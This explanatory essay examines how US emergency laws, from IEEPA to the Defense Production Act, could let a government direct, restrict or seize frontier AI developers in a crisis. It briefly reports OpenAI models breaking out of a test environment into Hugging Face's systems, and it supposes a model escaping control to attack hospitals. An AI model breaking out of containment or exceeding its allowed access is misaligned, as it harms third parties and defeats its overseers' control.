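# Emergency Powers and Control over AI in a Crisis

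## What are emergency powers, and what would it mean to control AI with them?

Emergency powers are legal powers that a government gains, or may use more freely, during a war, a disaster or a declared emergency. Governments have used them to ration copper, redirect vaccines, detain suspects and run railways. Most national constitutions provide for them. *Regulating European emergency powers* (Fernández Arribas, 2024) describes the usual arrangement as a temporary increase in executive power, subject to checks, that lets a government take extraordinary measures against a crisis and then restore the ordinary legal order.

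AI is a recent addition to the things a government might want to control this way. A few companies based in the United States and China make the most capable current models, known as frontier models. In 2026 the US government threatened to use a production law from the Korean War against one of these companies, Anthropic. A few months later it issued an order that led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models worldwide.

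### Declaring, using, ending

A legal emergency involves at least three separate decisions. The first is to formally declare the emergency. A declaration may change very little on its own, but it makes available standby powers that the legislature has already written into statute. The second decision is to use one of those powers, for instance by issuing an order to a company. The third is to end both the declaration and any orders issued under it, since an order can outlast its declaration and a declaration can outlast the crisis.

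John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino made similar distinctions in their 2004 typology of emergency powers. According to *Constitutional Designs of Emergency Provisions*, they ask who may proclaim an emergency and within what limits, which powers follow and who exercises them, and who decides that normal conditions have returned.

The separation matters because a check on one step doesn't constrain the others. Strict rules about declaring emergencies don't limit powers that need no declaration. For example, the Defense Production Act, the Korean War law used to threaten Anthropic, lets a president put defence contracts ahead of a company's other work even in peacetime. A country can also handle declarations well but still fail to end emergencies. *Chaos and Rules* (Gross, 2003) recounts that when two US senators, Frank Church and Charles Mathias, investigated in the early 1970s, they found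 that the country had been in a nearly continuous state of emergency since 1933, with almost 470 pieces of emergency legislation still in force.

### The basic designs

The oldest model is the Roman dictatorship. One of the two consuls, the republic's chief magistrates, named a dictator to deal with a specific problem, by custom for no more than six months. The dictator outranked every other magistrate, but the Senate kept some oversight, the tribunes who represented ordinary citizens kept their veto, and at least some dictators faced prosecution afterwards. Rome appointed dictators often until the war against Hannibal, then stopped for more than a century until the general Sulla revived the office in a much altered form. Julius Caesar held it for eleven days in 49 BC, then for a year, then on a ten-year grant, and from early 44 BC with no time limit, a few weeks before he was assassinated.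 The old office had been safe largely because someone else chose the dictator and the term was short, and neither was still true by 44 BC.

Many modern constitutions contain an emergency clause, which descends from this arrangement. Fernández Arribas breaks such a clause into four parts: the conditions for declaring an emergency, the allocation of powers, the checks on them, and the rights that the government may suspend. The argument for writing these down in advance is that governments will otherwise improvise. Fernández Arribas's example is the European Union, whose treaties contain only four narrow emergency provisions. During the financial crisis, some member states signed separate treaties outside EU law, with little parliamentary oversight. During the pandemic, the EU built a recovery fund partly on a treaty article that permits only temporary measures, though repaying the fund's debt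 will take nearly forty years. Machiavelli described the problem five centuries earlier, writing that a republic with no provision for dictatorship must either keep its rules and be ruined or break them.

Ferejohn and Pasquino's "legislative model" puts emergency powers in ordinary statutes instead. The legislature delegates special powers to the executive before or during a crisis, without formally changing the constitution. The United States mostly uses this model. Its appeal is that the legislature can amend or repeal these statutes, and a court can check an order against the statute's text. But the statutes accumulate, as the two senators discovered, and Fernández Arribas thinks the constitutional model is better.

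Oren Gross, a law professor writing just after the attacks of September 11, 2001, thought it naive or hypocritical to insist that the same rules hold in war and peace, since governments in real danger will break them. Gross thought bending the law to fit the emergency was worse, because the changes remain after the emergency ends. Under Gross's alternative, the Extra-Legal Measures model, officials who believe they must break the law do so openly and then submit to the public's judgement. The public, usually through its representatives, can ratify what they did, perhaps with an act giving them immunity. If the public rejects what they did, the officials may have to resign, pay damages or stand trial.

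Gross's test case is a suspect who has planted a bomb in a crowded shopping mall and will not say where it is. Gross would keep the ban on torture absolute, expect that the police might break it anyway, and let the public judge them afterwards. An act can be necessary and still be a wrong that somebody has to answer for, and the victim may still be able to claim compensation even if the public ratifies the act. Officials who cannot be sure the public will forgive them have a reason to hesitate before breaking the ban.

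Machiavelli also supplies the obvious objection, in a passage that opens a chapter of Gifford Archives' *The Ethics of Emergency*. He warns that once people get used to seeing the law broken for good ends, others will break it for bad ones on the same pretext. Gross can reply that the rule itself survives intact. This is true of the legal precedent, but less obviously true of the political one. The model also depends on officials being candid and on the public still being in a position to refuse. An AI crisis might not meet these conditions. A secret order to an AI developer, for example, would never come up for judgement.

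### Schmitt's two dictators

Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who sided with the Nazis after 1933, thought that every attempt to govern emergencies by law must fail. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* reconstructs his reasoning, legal rules give predictable results only when social conditions are roughly normal, and nobody can foresee what the next emergency will look like or what will be needed to end it. The law can therefore at most specify who decides, but cannot guide the decision. In Schmitt's view, the sovereign is whoever can in fact suspend the law and restore order, whether or not any constitution mentions them.

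This argument does not fully support Schmitt's conclusion. A legislature that cannot foresee every emergency can still set conditions for declaring one and prohibit some measures. In many democracies, nobody could successfully suspend the whole of the law, and it would be odd to conclude that they have no legal order. The claim that checks vanish in a crisis is also partly empirical, and *The Bound Executive* challenges it with a survey of how more than a hundred countries governed during the 2020 pandemic, covering the legal basis of each response and the role of courts and legislatures.

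Schmitt's distinction between commissarial and sovereign dictatorship is still useful. In a commissarial dictatorship, such as the Roman one, the dictator holds delegated power for a limited time to rescue an existing constitution. The governments of the French Revolution used equally drastic methods to make way for a new constitution in the name of the people, which Schmitt called sovereign dictatorship. An emergency order that suspends a dangerous AI model and then lapses fits the first type. An order that permanently put the most capable systems under an office nobody could overrule might look identical in the first week, but it would be closer to the second type, even if the constitution's wording never changed.

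### What there is to control

"Control over AI" covers several things, and a government could easily have some of them without the others.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) points out that weights are software, so people can copy and distribute them at will. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) observes that, unlike nuclear capability, they can spread around the world within hours. A government can therefore guard weights before they get out but has little hope of recalling them afterwards. Nor can it control a foreign company's model by giving orders to American companies. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3 and scheduled the publication of its weights for later that month. When British and American government testers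 had the model attack a simulated corporate network, it completed the whole attack once in ten tries, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). The strongest closed models, with their safeguards switched off, did so six or seven times in ten.

Computing power is much easier to take control of. It consists of chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity, and two countries control about ninety per cent of the computing power developers use to build and run frontier systems. It is the item on this list most like the steel and copper that older emergency laws dealt with.

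Much of a laboratory's knowledge about training its next model is in its employees' heads. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by the blogger jhallard, discusses this problem as one of tacit knowledge. A government that takes over a laboratory may lose this knowledge because the employees leave.

Release decisions determine who gets a model, when, and with which safeguards, while terms of use set out what customers may do with it. For example, Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon prohibited using its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

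It matters which of these a government targets. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in a test environment it believed was isolated, had broken into the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame poor containment by people and reject the popular story that the models had "gone rogue". Whichever explanation is right, a rule about public release would not have applied, because the break-in started inside a test.

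### Directing, restricting and seizing

A government directs a company when it makes the company do something. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes two things the Pentagon might have wanted. One was the same model without the contractual restrictions, which would change the terms of use. The other was a model retrained to remove its built-in restrictions, which would change the weights. Lawfare reported that by that Friday the administration had apparently dropped the threat and turned to formally designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk and banning its products across the government.

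Restricting means forbidding something, or allowing it only with permission. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it disabled the models for everybody, including the Americans the order did not cover. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. Access returned on 1 July. Export control is a standing power that needs no emergency declaration, so this was not strictly a use of emergency powers, but it is the best available example of what an emergency restriction would do.

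Seizure goes furthest, because the government takes possession of a company's property or runs its operations. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers a hypothetical case in which the US government has gathered the development of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) into a single project under its direct control. That would not require literal nationalization, though the result could be much the same. Some people do want literal nationalization. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold, whereas R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats such calls as the latest round of an argument that people have about every major technology. In mid-2026, President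 Trump talked about the government taking financial stakes in AI companies. This would not be seizure so long as the companies agreed to it, though *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (Masnick, 2026) attacks it as nationalization.

A government may not need to do any of this formally. Rozenshtein argues that Hegseth did not have to win in court for the February ultimatum to work, because a credible threat could be enough to change the company's behavior.

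### Too late, or for too long

One danger is that a government cannot act in time. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that, over about eighteen months, the best public models went from almost no progress on a realistic simulated attack on a company's network to completing more than half of it, at about £65 an attempt. Legislatures rarely move that fast. *The Closing Window* (2026) is about the prospect of governments losing the ability to restrain advanced AI altogether. People who worry about this want powers ready beforehand, and they have a constitutional argument as well as a practical one. Fernández Arribas argues that a badly handled crisis does more lasting damage to a constitution than temporarily suspending parts of it.

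The other danger is that the government keeps its emergency powers after the crisis ends. Gross lists crises that left the executive permanently stronger: the Depression and the Second World War in the United States, the First World War in Britain, and the Algerian War in France. The claim that government power grows in a crisis and then shrinks only part of the way back is called the ratchet effect. The worry is greater with AI, because an executive that kept control of the most capable systems might also gain the means to resist giving them up.

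An AI crisis and the abuse of emergency powers are both dangers, and precautions against either tend to worsen the other. Powers broad enough for an unforeseen crisis are easy to abuse, but requiring approval first could delay a response by days when a model's weights can spread in hours. No one can count on correcting a mistake later, because published weights cannot be recalled and whoever gains power over AI might not give it up.

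## Which US emergency laws reach AI companies?

Congress wrote the main US emergency statutes between 1916 and 1977, with munitions plants, radio stations and foreign bank accounts in mind. How far they reach AI companies depends largely on how judges would interpret words like "plant", "article" and "property". Roughly speaking, these laws apply more easily to data centres than to models, and more easily to foreign companies' models than to American companies' models.

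### How a declaration opens the powers

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president declares an emergency by sending a proclamation to Congress and publishing it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The president must also specify the provisions of law under which the government will act, as Kranz (2026) explains in *One year of Trump’s “Energy Emergency” in Context and in Court*. The government can then use those provisions, subject to the conditions in each. The president can name them in the declaration or in a later executive order, and so can add new powers to an emergency years after declaring it.

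The Act does not define "national emergency", require the president to find particular facts, or provide for court review. Any real limits are in the individual statutes, many of which have none. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) reports that nearly 100 provisions have no meaningful condition except the declaration of an emergency.

The standard counts come from *A Guide to Emergency Powers and their Use* (2018), which the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, updates periodically. It lists 137 provisions that a president can activate alone and 13 more that need Congress to act, in areas ranging from agriculture to military deployment. In *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, Goitein worries about some of them, including powers to take over communications facilities, freeze Americans' assets without a judge's approval and control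 domestic transport.

By June 2026, the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* listed 91 declarations. Its notes indicate that about fifty were still in force, the oldest dating from the Iran hostage crisis of 1979. A year earlier, The Conference Board's *Policy Backgrounder* put the number in force at 52, all but three of which involved a sanctions law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA).

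A president who wanted to act on AI might not need to declare a new emergency, because so many are already in force. In 2015 President Obama declared an emergency over malicious cyber activity from abroad. President Biden amended it in his 2023 executive order on AI, which directed the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be used in cyberattacks. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the 2015 emergency is still in force. Another emergency, which Biden declared in August 2023, restricts American investment in Chinese AI.

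### Two emergencies about electricity

Trump declared an emergency over the electricity grid on 26 August 2026. The White House's order, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), cites both IEEPA and the National Emergencies Act. IEEPA requires a foreign threat, and Trump identified one in foreign-made grid equipment that might contain digital backdoors. The order also reasons that AI data centres have made the country more dependent on reliable power and an attack on the grid more damaging.

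Naming IEEPA gave Trump the law's powers over transactions, and he delegated them to the energy secretary. The secretary can now block the purchase, import or installation of foreign-produced equipment from suppliers tied to certain foreign governments if it poses an undue risk. The secretary can also make owners isolate, replace or remove equipment they have already installed.

The listed equipment includes transformers, batteries, backup generators and some uninterruptible power supplies, all of which large data centres buy. But the order covers only items used in the substations, control rooms and generating stations of the bulk-power system, not in local distribution. A data-centre campus with its own gas turbines or high-voltage substation may well fall inside this definition, though its chips and servers don't. The law firm Pillsbury has advised developers and operators to start mapping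 their supply chains and installed equipment now. The Energy Department has until 24 December to publish any rules it needs. The order could make a data centre slower or more expensive to build, but it gives the government no control over what the operator runs there.

AI was closer to being a beneficiary of the national energy emergency that Trump declared on 20 January 2025. The declaration cited high prices, inadequate supply and the electricity that the "next generation of technology" would need. The Energy Department then ordered several ageing power plants to stay open, including the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan, which was due to close on 31 May 2025. In its second 90-day order for Campbell, the department cited a forecast of "prolific growth of data centers for the development of AI". Complying with the first order alone cost a net $53 million. Kranz reports that by January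 2026, orders like these covered more than 3.5 gigawatts of coal-fired capacity.

The legal basis for the plant orders was section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which doesn't require a presidential declaration. For those orders, the declaration mattered mainly as a signal of what the president wanted. It did have a direct legal effect under the Defense Production Act, where it made available a waiver whose only condition is that a national emergency exists. Diamond thinks the emergency is a pretext, because the same administration was blocking wind farms. That seems a fair objection even if demand is really growing, because a government worried about running out of electricity would not normally turn away new supply.

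So far the energy emergency has helped data centres by keeping plants running at other people's expense. But section 202(c) also covers the delivery of electricity. In a severe shortage, the department could in principle use it to send power to a city instead of a training run.

### Foreign threats and foreign property

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), passed in 1977, is the emergency law presidents use most. To use it, the president must declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or in substantial part from outside the United States. Each new threat requires a new declaration. The president can then investigate, block, regulate, compel or prohibit almost any dealing in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The Supreme Court held in February 2026 that these powers do not include imposing tariffs.

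If an American company's model escaped its developer's control and started attacking hospitals, the threat wouldn't be obviously foreign, although the government could point to foreigners who might steal or misuse the model. The government would also need to show a foreign interest in the property, but presidents read "any interest" broadly. The August grid order, for example, counts an interest in a contract to supply equipment. Frontier developers have foreign customers and investors, so government lawyers would find a qualifying interest. They would have more trouble justifying an order that controlled the whole company because of one part of its business.

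Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, considered whether the president could use IEEPA to make American AI labs submit new models for government vetting. They thought courts would probably reject this as stretching the law too far.

IEEPA fits foreign models much better. A president who wanted to keep China's Kimi K3 out of American data centres could point to a foreign developer and readily allege a foreign threat. But since 1988 Congress has barred presidents from using IEEPA to regulate, even indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials". A 1994 amendment extended this exemption to every format and medium, with CD-ROMs and news feeds among its examples. In 2020 Trump used an existing IEEPA emergency against TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, and federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia blocked the restrictions partly because users' videos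 were informational materials.

It is unclear whether model weights fall under IEEPA's exemption for informational materials. A developer would argue that weights are a file of numbers that people publish and download, much like the contents of a CD-ROM. The government would reply that people use weights rather than read them, so they are more like machinery than a book. The government's case is stronger for exports, because the exemption excludes exports already covered by certain export-control laws, and Treasury's sanctions rules deny it to software under those controls. IEEPA might therefore be a safer basis for blocking exports of American weights than for blocking imports of published Chinese weights.

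IEEPA is weak as a seizure law. It lets the president freeze property, which leaves the owner with legal title but no use of it. The Treasury froze the assets of charities based in the United States after the September 11 attacks, so a freeze on an American organisation is possible if the foreign link is strong enough. Confiscation requires armed hostilities or a foreign attack, and the property must belong to a foreign enemy. Despite these limits, according to Goitein, one of Trump's attorneys urged him to seize voting machines under IEEPA after the 2020 election, and Trump seriously considered it.

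### Networks and patents

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 appears to let the president shut down the internet, and AI services with it, but it gives the president different powers over radio and wires, with different triggers. The president need only proclaim a national emergency to close radio stations or put them under government control. To use the power over wires and cables, which Congress added in January 1942, the president must proclaim a war or a threat of war.

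AI services depend mostly on wire communication, because a model's answers leave the data centre by fibre-optic cable. In an ordinary national emergency, section 706 would give the president power only over radio equipment. If the president proclaimed a threat of war, he could also close a "facility or station for wire communication" or hand it to a government department, with compensation for the owner. The Act's definition of wire communication includes facilities and services incidental to transmission, which might be broad enough for the government to disconnect a data centre, but it is hard to see how training a model counts as transmission. Section 706 also doesn't let the government demand a copy of the weights or change how a model behaves. Ball and Frazier dismissed both section 706 and IEEPA as a basis for compulsory vetting.

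Disconnection would still be useful in some emergencies. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, for example, the obvious remedy was to cut the network link. But a cooperative developer can do that itself faster than a president can proclaim a threat of war, so section 706 would matter mainly if the developer refused or had lost control of its machines.

The government can use the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 without declaring an emergency. If a defence agency believes that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents orders the applicant to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. The order lasts a year and the government can renew it. During a declared emergency, the order can stay in force until six months after the emergency ends. Applicants who obey the order can claim compensation. Breaking it can lead to loss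 of the patent and up to two years in prison.

An agency could use the Invention Secrecy Act to have the Commissioner of Patents keep a new training method or chip design secret, but only if the inventor has applied for a patent. Developers generally protect weights and training methods as trade secrets instead, and frequent secrecy orders would presumably persuade more companies not to file.

### Taking possession of a plant

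Two older provisions authorise the government to take over private industrial plants. Both are still in the US Code, and the Commerce Department's regulations on priority defence orders rely on them.

The first, 50 U.S.C. 3816, comes from the Selective Service Act of 1948, the military draft law. It requires neither a war nor a declaration, though people usually group it with wartime powers. The president can place an order with any "plant, mine, or other facility" for articles or materials that Congress has authorised the government to buy exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons programme. If the company refuses the order, fails to give it priority or doesn't deliver on time, the president can take immediate possession of the facility and run it. The government must pay fair compensation, and wilful refusal is a crime punishable by up to three years in prison.

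The industrial-mobilisation section of Title 10, formerly section 2538, goes back to 1916 and applies only in war or when war is imminent. It lets the president order "necessary products or materials" of a kind that a company makes or could make. If the company refuses the order or will not sell at a reasonable price, the government can take over any plant that can produce arms or necessary supplies for the armed forces. The owner receives a fair rent.

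These provisions exist to get supplies for the military. The government can take possession only after a company has failed to supply what it ordered, so neither provision would let a president take over an AI laboratory simply because its model was dangerous. It is also doubtful that they cover software, because "articles", "materials" and "manufacture" all suggest physical goods. In the nearest ruling, a trade case called *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), a federal appeals court held that "articles" in the Tariff Act means material things and does not include digital files sent over the internet. A court might read a defence statute more broadly, since the armed forces now routinely buy software.

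A government could seize a data centre more easily than the model inside it, because a data centre is a physical facility. The government would then also have any disks that held the weights, but whether it could lawfully use them is a separate question.

### Acting without a statute

If no statute fits, a president may claim that the Constitution grants the power. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman believed that a stoppage would endanger the troops, and hours before the strike he ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to seize most of the country's steel mills. The companies' managers kept running the mills, now on the government's behalf. Truman reported to Congress, which neither approved the seizure nor stopped it.

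The Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion held that the president's power to act must come from a statute or from the Constitution, and that neither authorised the seizure. Being commander in chief did not entitle Truman to seize private property to keep a labour dispute from stopping production. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and had decided against it. Two statutes, including the 1948 draft law, did allow seizure under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it hadn't met them.

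Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which sorts presidential action into three categories:

- When Congress has authorised the action, the president's power is at its greatest.
- When Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden it, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome depends on events as much as on legal theory.
- When the action goes against what Congress wants, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb". The president can then win only if the Constitution gives the power to the president and keeps Congress out of it.

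Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category. Seizing an AI laboratory would probably belong there too, since Congress has attached conditions to its seizure laws and the president would be ignoring them. A temporary order to stop running a dangerous model is harder to place, but Congress has said much less about such orders, which suggests the zone of twilight. If the order amounted to a ban on importing or exporting model weights, however, and weights count as informational materials, IEEPA's exemption for such materials would suggest that Congress had already refused the power.

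A president facing a real AI catastrophe would have better arguments than Truman had. Justice Tom Clark voted against the seizure but thought the Constitution gives the president extensive authority in a grave emergency when Congress has laid down no procedure for dealing with it. The three dissenters would have allowed the seizure. Presidents have also long claimed a power to repel sudden attacks, and a court might be reluctant to deny it while an AI model was disabling hospitals. Jackson warned against being too accommodating, because emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". Diamond thinks Trump's second term has proved Jackson right.

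### What the government would have to pay

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use. Under fairly familiar law, the government would pay market value for a data centre it kept or rent for one it returned, and possibly more. After the Army took over an Omaha laundry during the Second World War, the Supreme Court held in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) that the owner could also claim for the value of the customers it lost while the Army was in control.

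Weights are more difficult because the government could take a copy and leave the company with the original, though it would still have taken something. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Takings Clause and that their value lies in the owner's ability to keep others out. The company's loss would therefore depend on what the government did with its copy. If the government kept it secret and used it only for its own work, the loss would look like an unpaid licence fee. Publishing the weights or giving them to a competitor could destroy most of their value.

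Courts normally set compensation at what a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller, and they measure the owner's loss rather than the government's gain. Frontier developers sell access to their best models but rarely sell the weights, so the weights have no obvious market price. Estimates based on training cost and expected future revenue could differ widely, and both would need adjusting for how quickly a model goes out of date. The emergency could also lower the price if the model had caused it, since few buyers would then want the model.

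The government might owe a company nothing for forbidding it to use its own model. In 1942 the War Production Board ordered most American gold mines to close, hoping that the miners would move to more essential work. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) that this was not a taking, because the government had not taken possession of the mines or used them. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), it denied compensation for oil facilities in Manila that the Army had destroyed to keep them from the Japanese. That precedent would help the government if it deleted a model's weights to keep them from an enemy. A company facing a long ban could still sue under the general test for regulations that go too far, though such claims usually fail. The test weighs the company's financial loss, its investors' reasonable expectations and the character of the government's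 action.

The Takings Clause therefore gives the government a financial reason to restrict AI companies instead of seizing them. The clause would rarely delay a seizure, because owners generally have to sue for compensation afterwards.

The table compares what each statute would let the government do to an AI company.

| Statute | What opens the power | Directing | Restricting | Seizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
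| IEEPA | Declared emergency over a largely foreign threat | Only dealings in property with a foreign interest | Strongest against foreign models, customers and investors; informational materials exempt | Can freeze assets; can confiscate only a foreign enemy's property, after an attack or during hostilities |
| Communications Act, section 706 | Any proclaimed national emergency for radio; war or threat of war for wires | Priority for defence messages in wartime | Might disconnect a data centre | Communications facilities, with compensation |
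| Invention Secrecy Act | An agency's security objection to a patent application | No | Disclosure of the invention in the application | No |
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | Energy Department finding of an electricity emergency | Power plants and grid operators | Perhaps indirectly, by deciding where power goes | No |
| 50 U.S.C. 3816 | Military need for an order; seizure only if the company fails to fill it | Supply of articles and materials; software doubtful | No | Plants and facilities, possibly including data centres |
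| Title 10, formerly section 2538 | War, or imminent war; seizure only after a refusal | Supply of products and materials; software doubtful | No | Plants that can make military supplies; data centres uncertain |

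## What can the Defense Production Act make an AI developer do?

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government require an AI developer to fill its orders before those of other customers, and nobody seriously disputes this. The Act also gives the government a fairly good claim to information about a developer's models. Lawyers disagree about whether it could force a developer to sell a model on terms the developer has rejected, and the case for forcing a developer to train a different model is even weaker. The president can try any of these measures without declaring an emergency.

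### What is left of the 1950 Act

Three of the Act's original seven titles are still in force, and Title I is the one that lets the government compel companies to act. Under 50 U.S.C. 4511(a), the president can make companies perform defence contracts before all others, make any capable company accept such a contract, and allocate materials, services and facilities. A contract given priority this way is called a rated order. An allocation goes further, because the government decides who gets a resource, how much and on what conditions. During the Korean War the government used allocations to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian production. Doubt about whether software is an "article" weakens the wartime seizure statutes, but it hardly arises under Title I, because Title I covers services as well as materials.

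Title III instead lets the government lend to companies, guarantee their loans, subsidise them or promise to buy what they make. The government could fund chip factories or power plants near data centres this way, but a company can turn the money down.

Title VII contains the Act's definitions and gives the government power to demand information. It also allows voluntary agreements, in which competing companies plan together with the government's approval and gain a defence against antitrust claims. No company has to join one, but this could be one of the more useful parts of the Act in an AI crisis, since rival developers might otherwise worry that agreeing to hold back a dangerous model would look like forming a cartel.

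Until Congress let it lapse in 1953, Title II of the Act gave the president a broader power to requisition equipment, supplies and materials for defence, with compensation. It was one of the two seizure laws whose conditions Truman had not met when he seized the steel mills in 1952, and the government's lawyers complained that its procedure was too cumbersome for the crisis. If Title II were still in force, a president might try to use it to requisition a copy of a developer's weights. Under Title I, the president would have to order the weights as a product, and frontier developers don't normally sell them.

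### National defence without a war

Title I applies whenever the president thinks an order is "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". Congress has widened the meaning of "national defense" over the decades, and it now covers military and energy production, homeland security, space, stockpiling, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure, including computer systems. The Defense Department has estimated that it places about 300,000 rated orders in an ordinary year, most of them unrelated to any emergency.

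Declaring a national emergency mainly removes procedural requirements under the Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must normally notify Congress before making Title III loans that total more than $50 million, but can waive the notice during a declared emergency.

Title I lets the president control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without causing appreciable hardship. Rationing AI chips across the economy would require this finding, but an order to a single AI developer probably would not.

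People with quite different politics find the Act's breadth striking. Farber (2026) remarks in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?* that a truly socialist president would do well to read it carefully. Grabow (2026) complains in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime mobilisation tool into a way to subsidise favoured industries.

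### Following one rated order

Suppose the Pentagon wants six months of heavy use of Anthropic's Claude to plan military logistics. A 2012 executive order gave the Commerce Department Title I authority over most of civilian industry, and Commerce lets the Defense Department place rated orders itself, so a contracting officer can issue this one. The order needs a priority rating, a delivery date, an authorised signature and a statement that the company must follow the regulations. Most rated orders carry the rating DO. A few programmes have the higher DX rating, which takes priority over DO, and both take priority over unrated orders.

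Anthropic would have fifteen working days to accept or reject a DO order, and ten for a DX order. The deadline for an emergency-preparedness order can be as short as six hours if the disaster has already happened.

The default is that the company must accept. It cannot charge the government more than it charges comparable customers. If it cannot deliver by the date in the order, it has to reject that date and offer the earliest one it can meet. Otherwise it needs one of the grounds for refusal in 15 C.F.R. 700.13(c). Three of these could matter to an AI developer:

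- The buyer will not meet the company's regularly established terms of sale or payment.
- The order is for an item the company doesn't supply or a service it doesn't perform.
- The company makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years.

A developer could use the last ground to withhold a model that it runs internally but has never released. However, the Commerce Department can direct a company to accept an order even when one of these grounds applies.

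If Anthropic accepted the rated order, it would have to delay other customers' work where necessary. It would also have to pass the rating on to its suppliers, so a cloud company that rents it computing power would have to put this work first too. The Act protects companies from damages claims by customers whose work they delay to comply.

Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. A frontier developer could easily pay the fine, but its executives would presumably take the prison term seriously. The government can also ask a federal court to order compliance.

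A company that objects can ask Commerce for an exception and appeal a denial, but it has to comply in the meantime. It can also sue, because the Act exempts the government's orders from most of the usual rulemaking procedures but not from the federal law on judicial review. According to Rozenshtein, Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the Act applies to AI, advises companies to comply under protest and immediately seek a temporary restraining order, which a court can sometimes grant within days.

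### Biden's reporting duty

The government first used the Act on frontier AI to collect information. Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, used the information power in Title VII to require companies training the largest models to report on their training runs, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Until the Commerce Department set a different threshold, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, more than any publicly known model had used at the time. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

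Republicans called this overreach. The legal objection was that the information power exists to help the government administer the Act and study whether American industry can support national defence. The Biden administration was not trying to buy anything and had not identified a shortage, so critics could fairly say that it was using a production law to start regulating AI safety without asking Congress.

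The administration had a reasonable answer. The Commerce Department routinely surveys industries under the same power, and it can hardly judge whether the armed forces can rely on AI without knowing whether the models are secure. The reporting duty also required companies only to share test results, not to run tests or pass them. The administration's reading of the statute seems to me the better one, at least for questions about security and capacity, but no court ever ruled on it. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, before the rule was final.

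### The February ultimatum

Defense Secretary Hegseth's threat to Anthropic in February 2026 was a much larger step, because he was apparently relying on Title I's power to compel companies. The dispute began in January, when Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. The order conflicted with Anthropic's bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, which the Pentagon had originally accepted. According to Rozenshtein, other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the new terms for unclassified work, and xAI had accepted them for classified work too.

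The strength of the government's case depends on what it demands.

If the Pentagon had wanted only priority access to Claude, ahead of other customers, it would almost certainly have won. The government regularly uses rated orders for software and IT services. Anthropic's best objections would have been practical, such as a lack of computing power to meet the delivery date. But priority access would not have changed the model or the contract, which were what Hegseth was complaining about.

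If the government demanded the same model without the contractual limits, it would argue that it wants an existing product, because the weights and capabilities stay the same and only the terms of sale change. Anthropic could reply that it doesn't offer unrestricted Claude to anyone, so the government is demanding a new service. Anthropic could also refuse the order because the buyer rejects its regular terms, although the Commerce Department could override that refusal.

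The government's other route is the Act's allocation power, which lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary or appropriate. Rozenshtein thinks this language arguably favours the government. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, is warier. He notes that presidents have barely used the power since the Korean War, and describes its wording as the kind that "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching".

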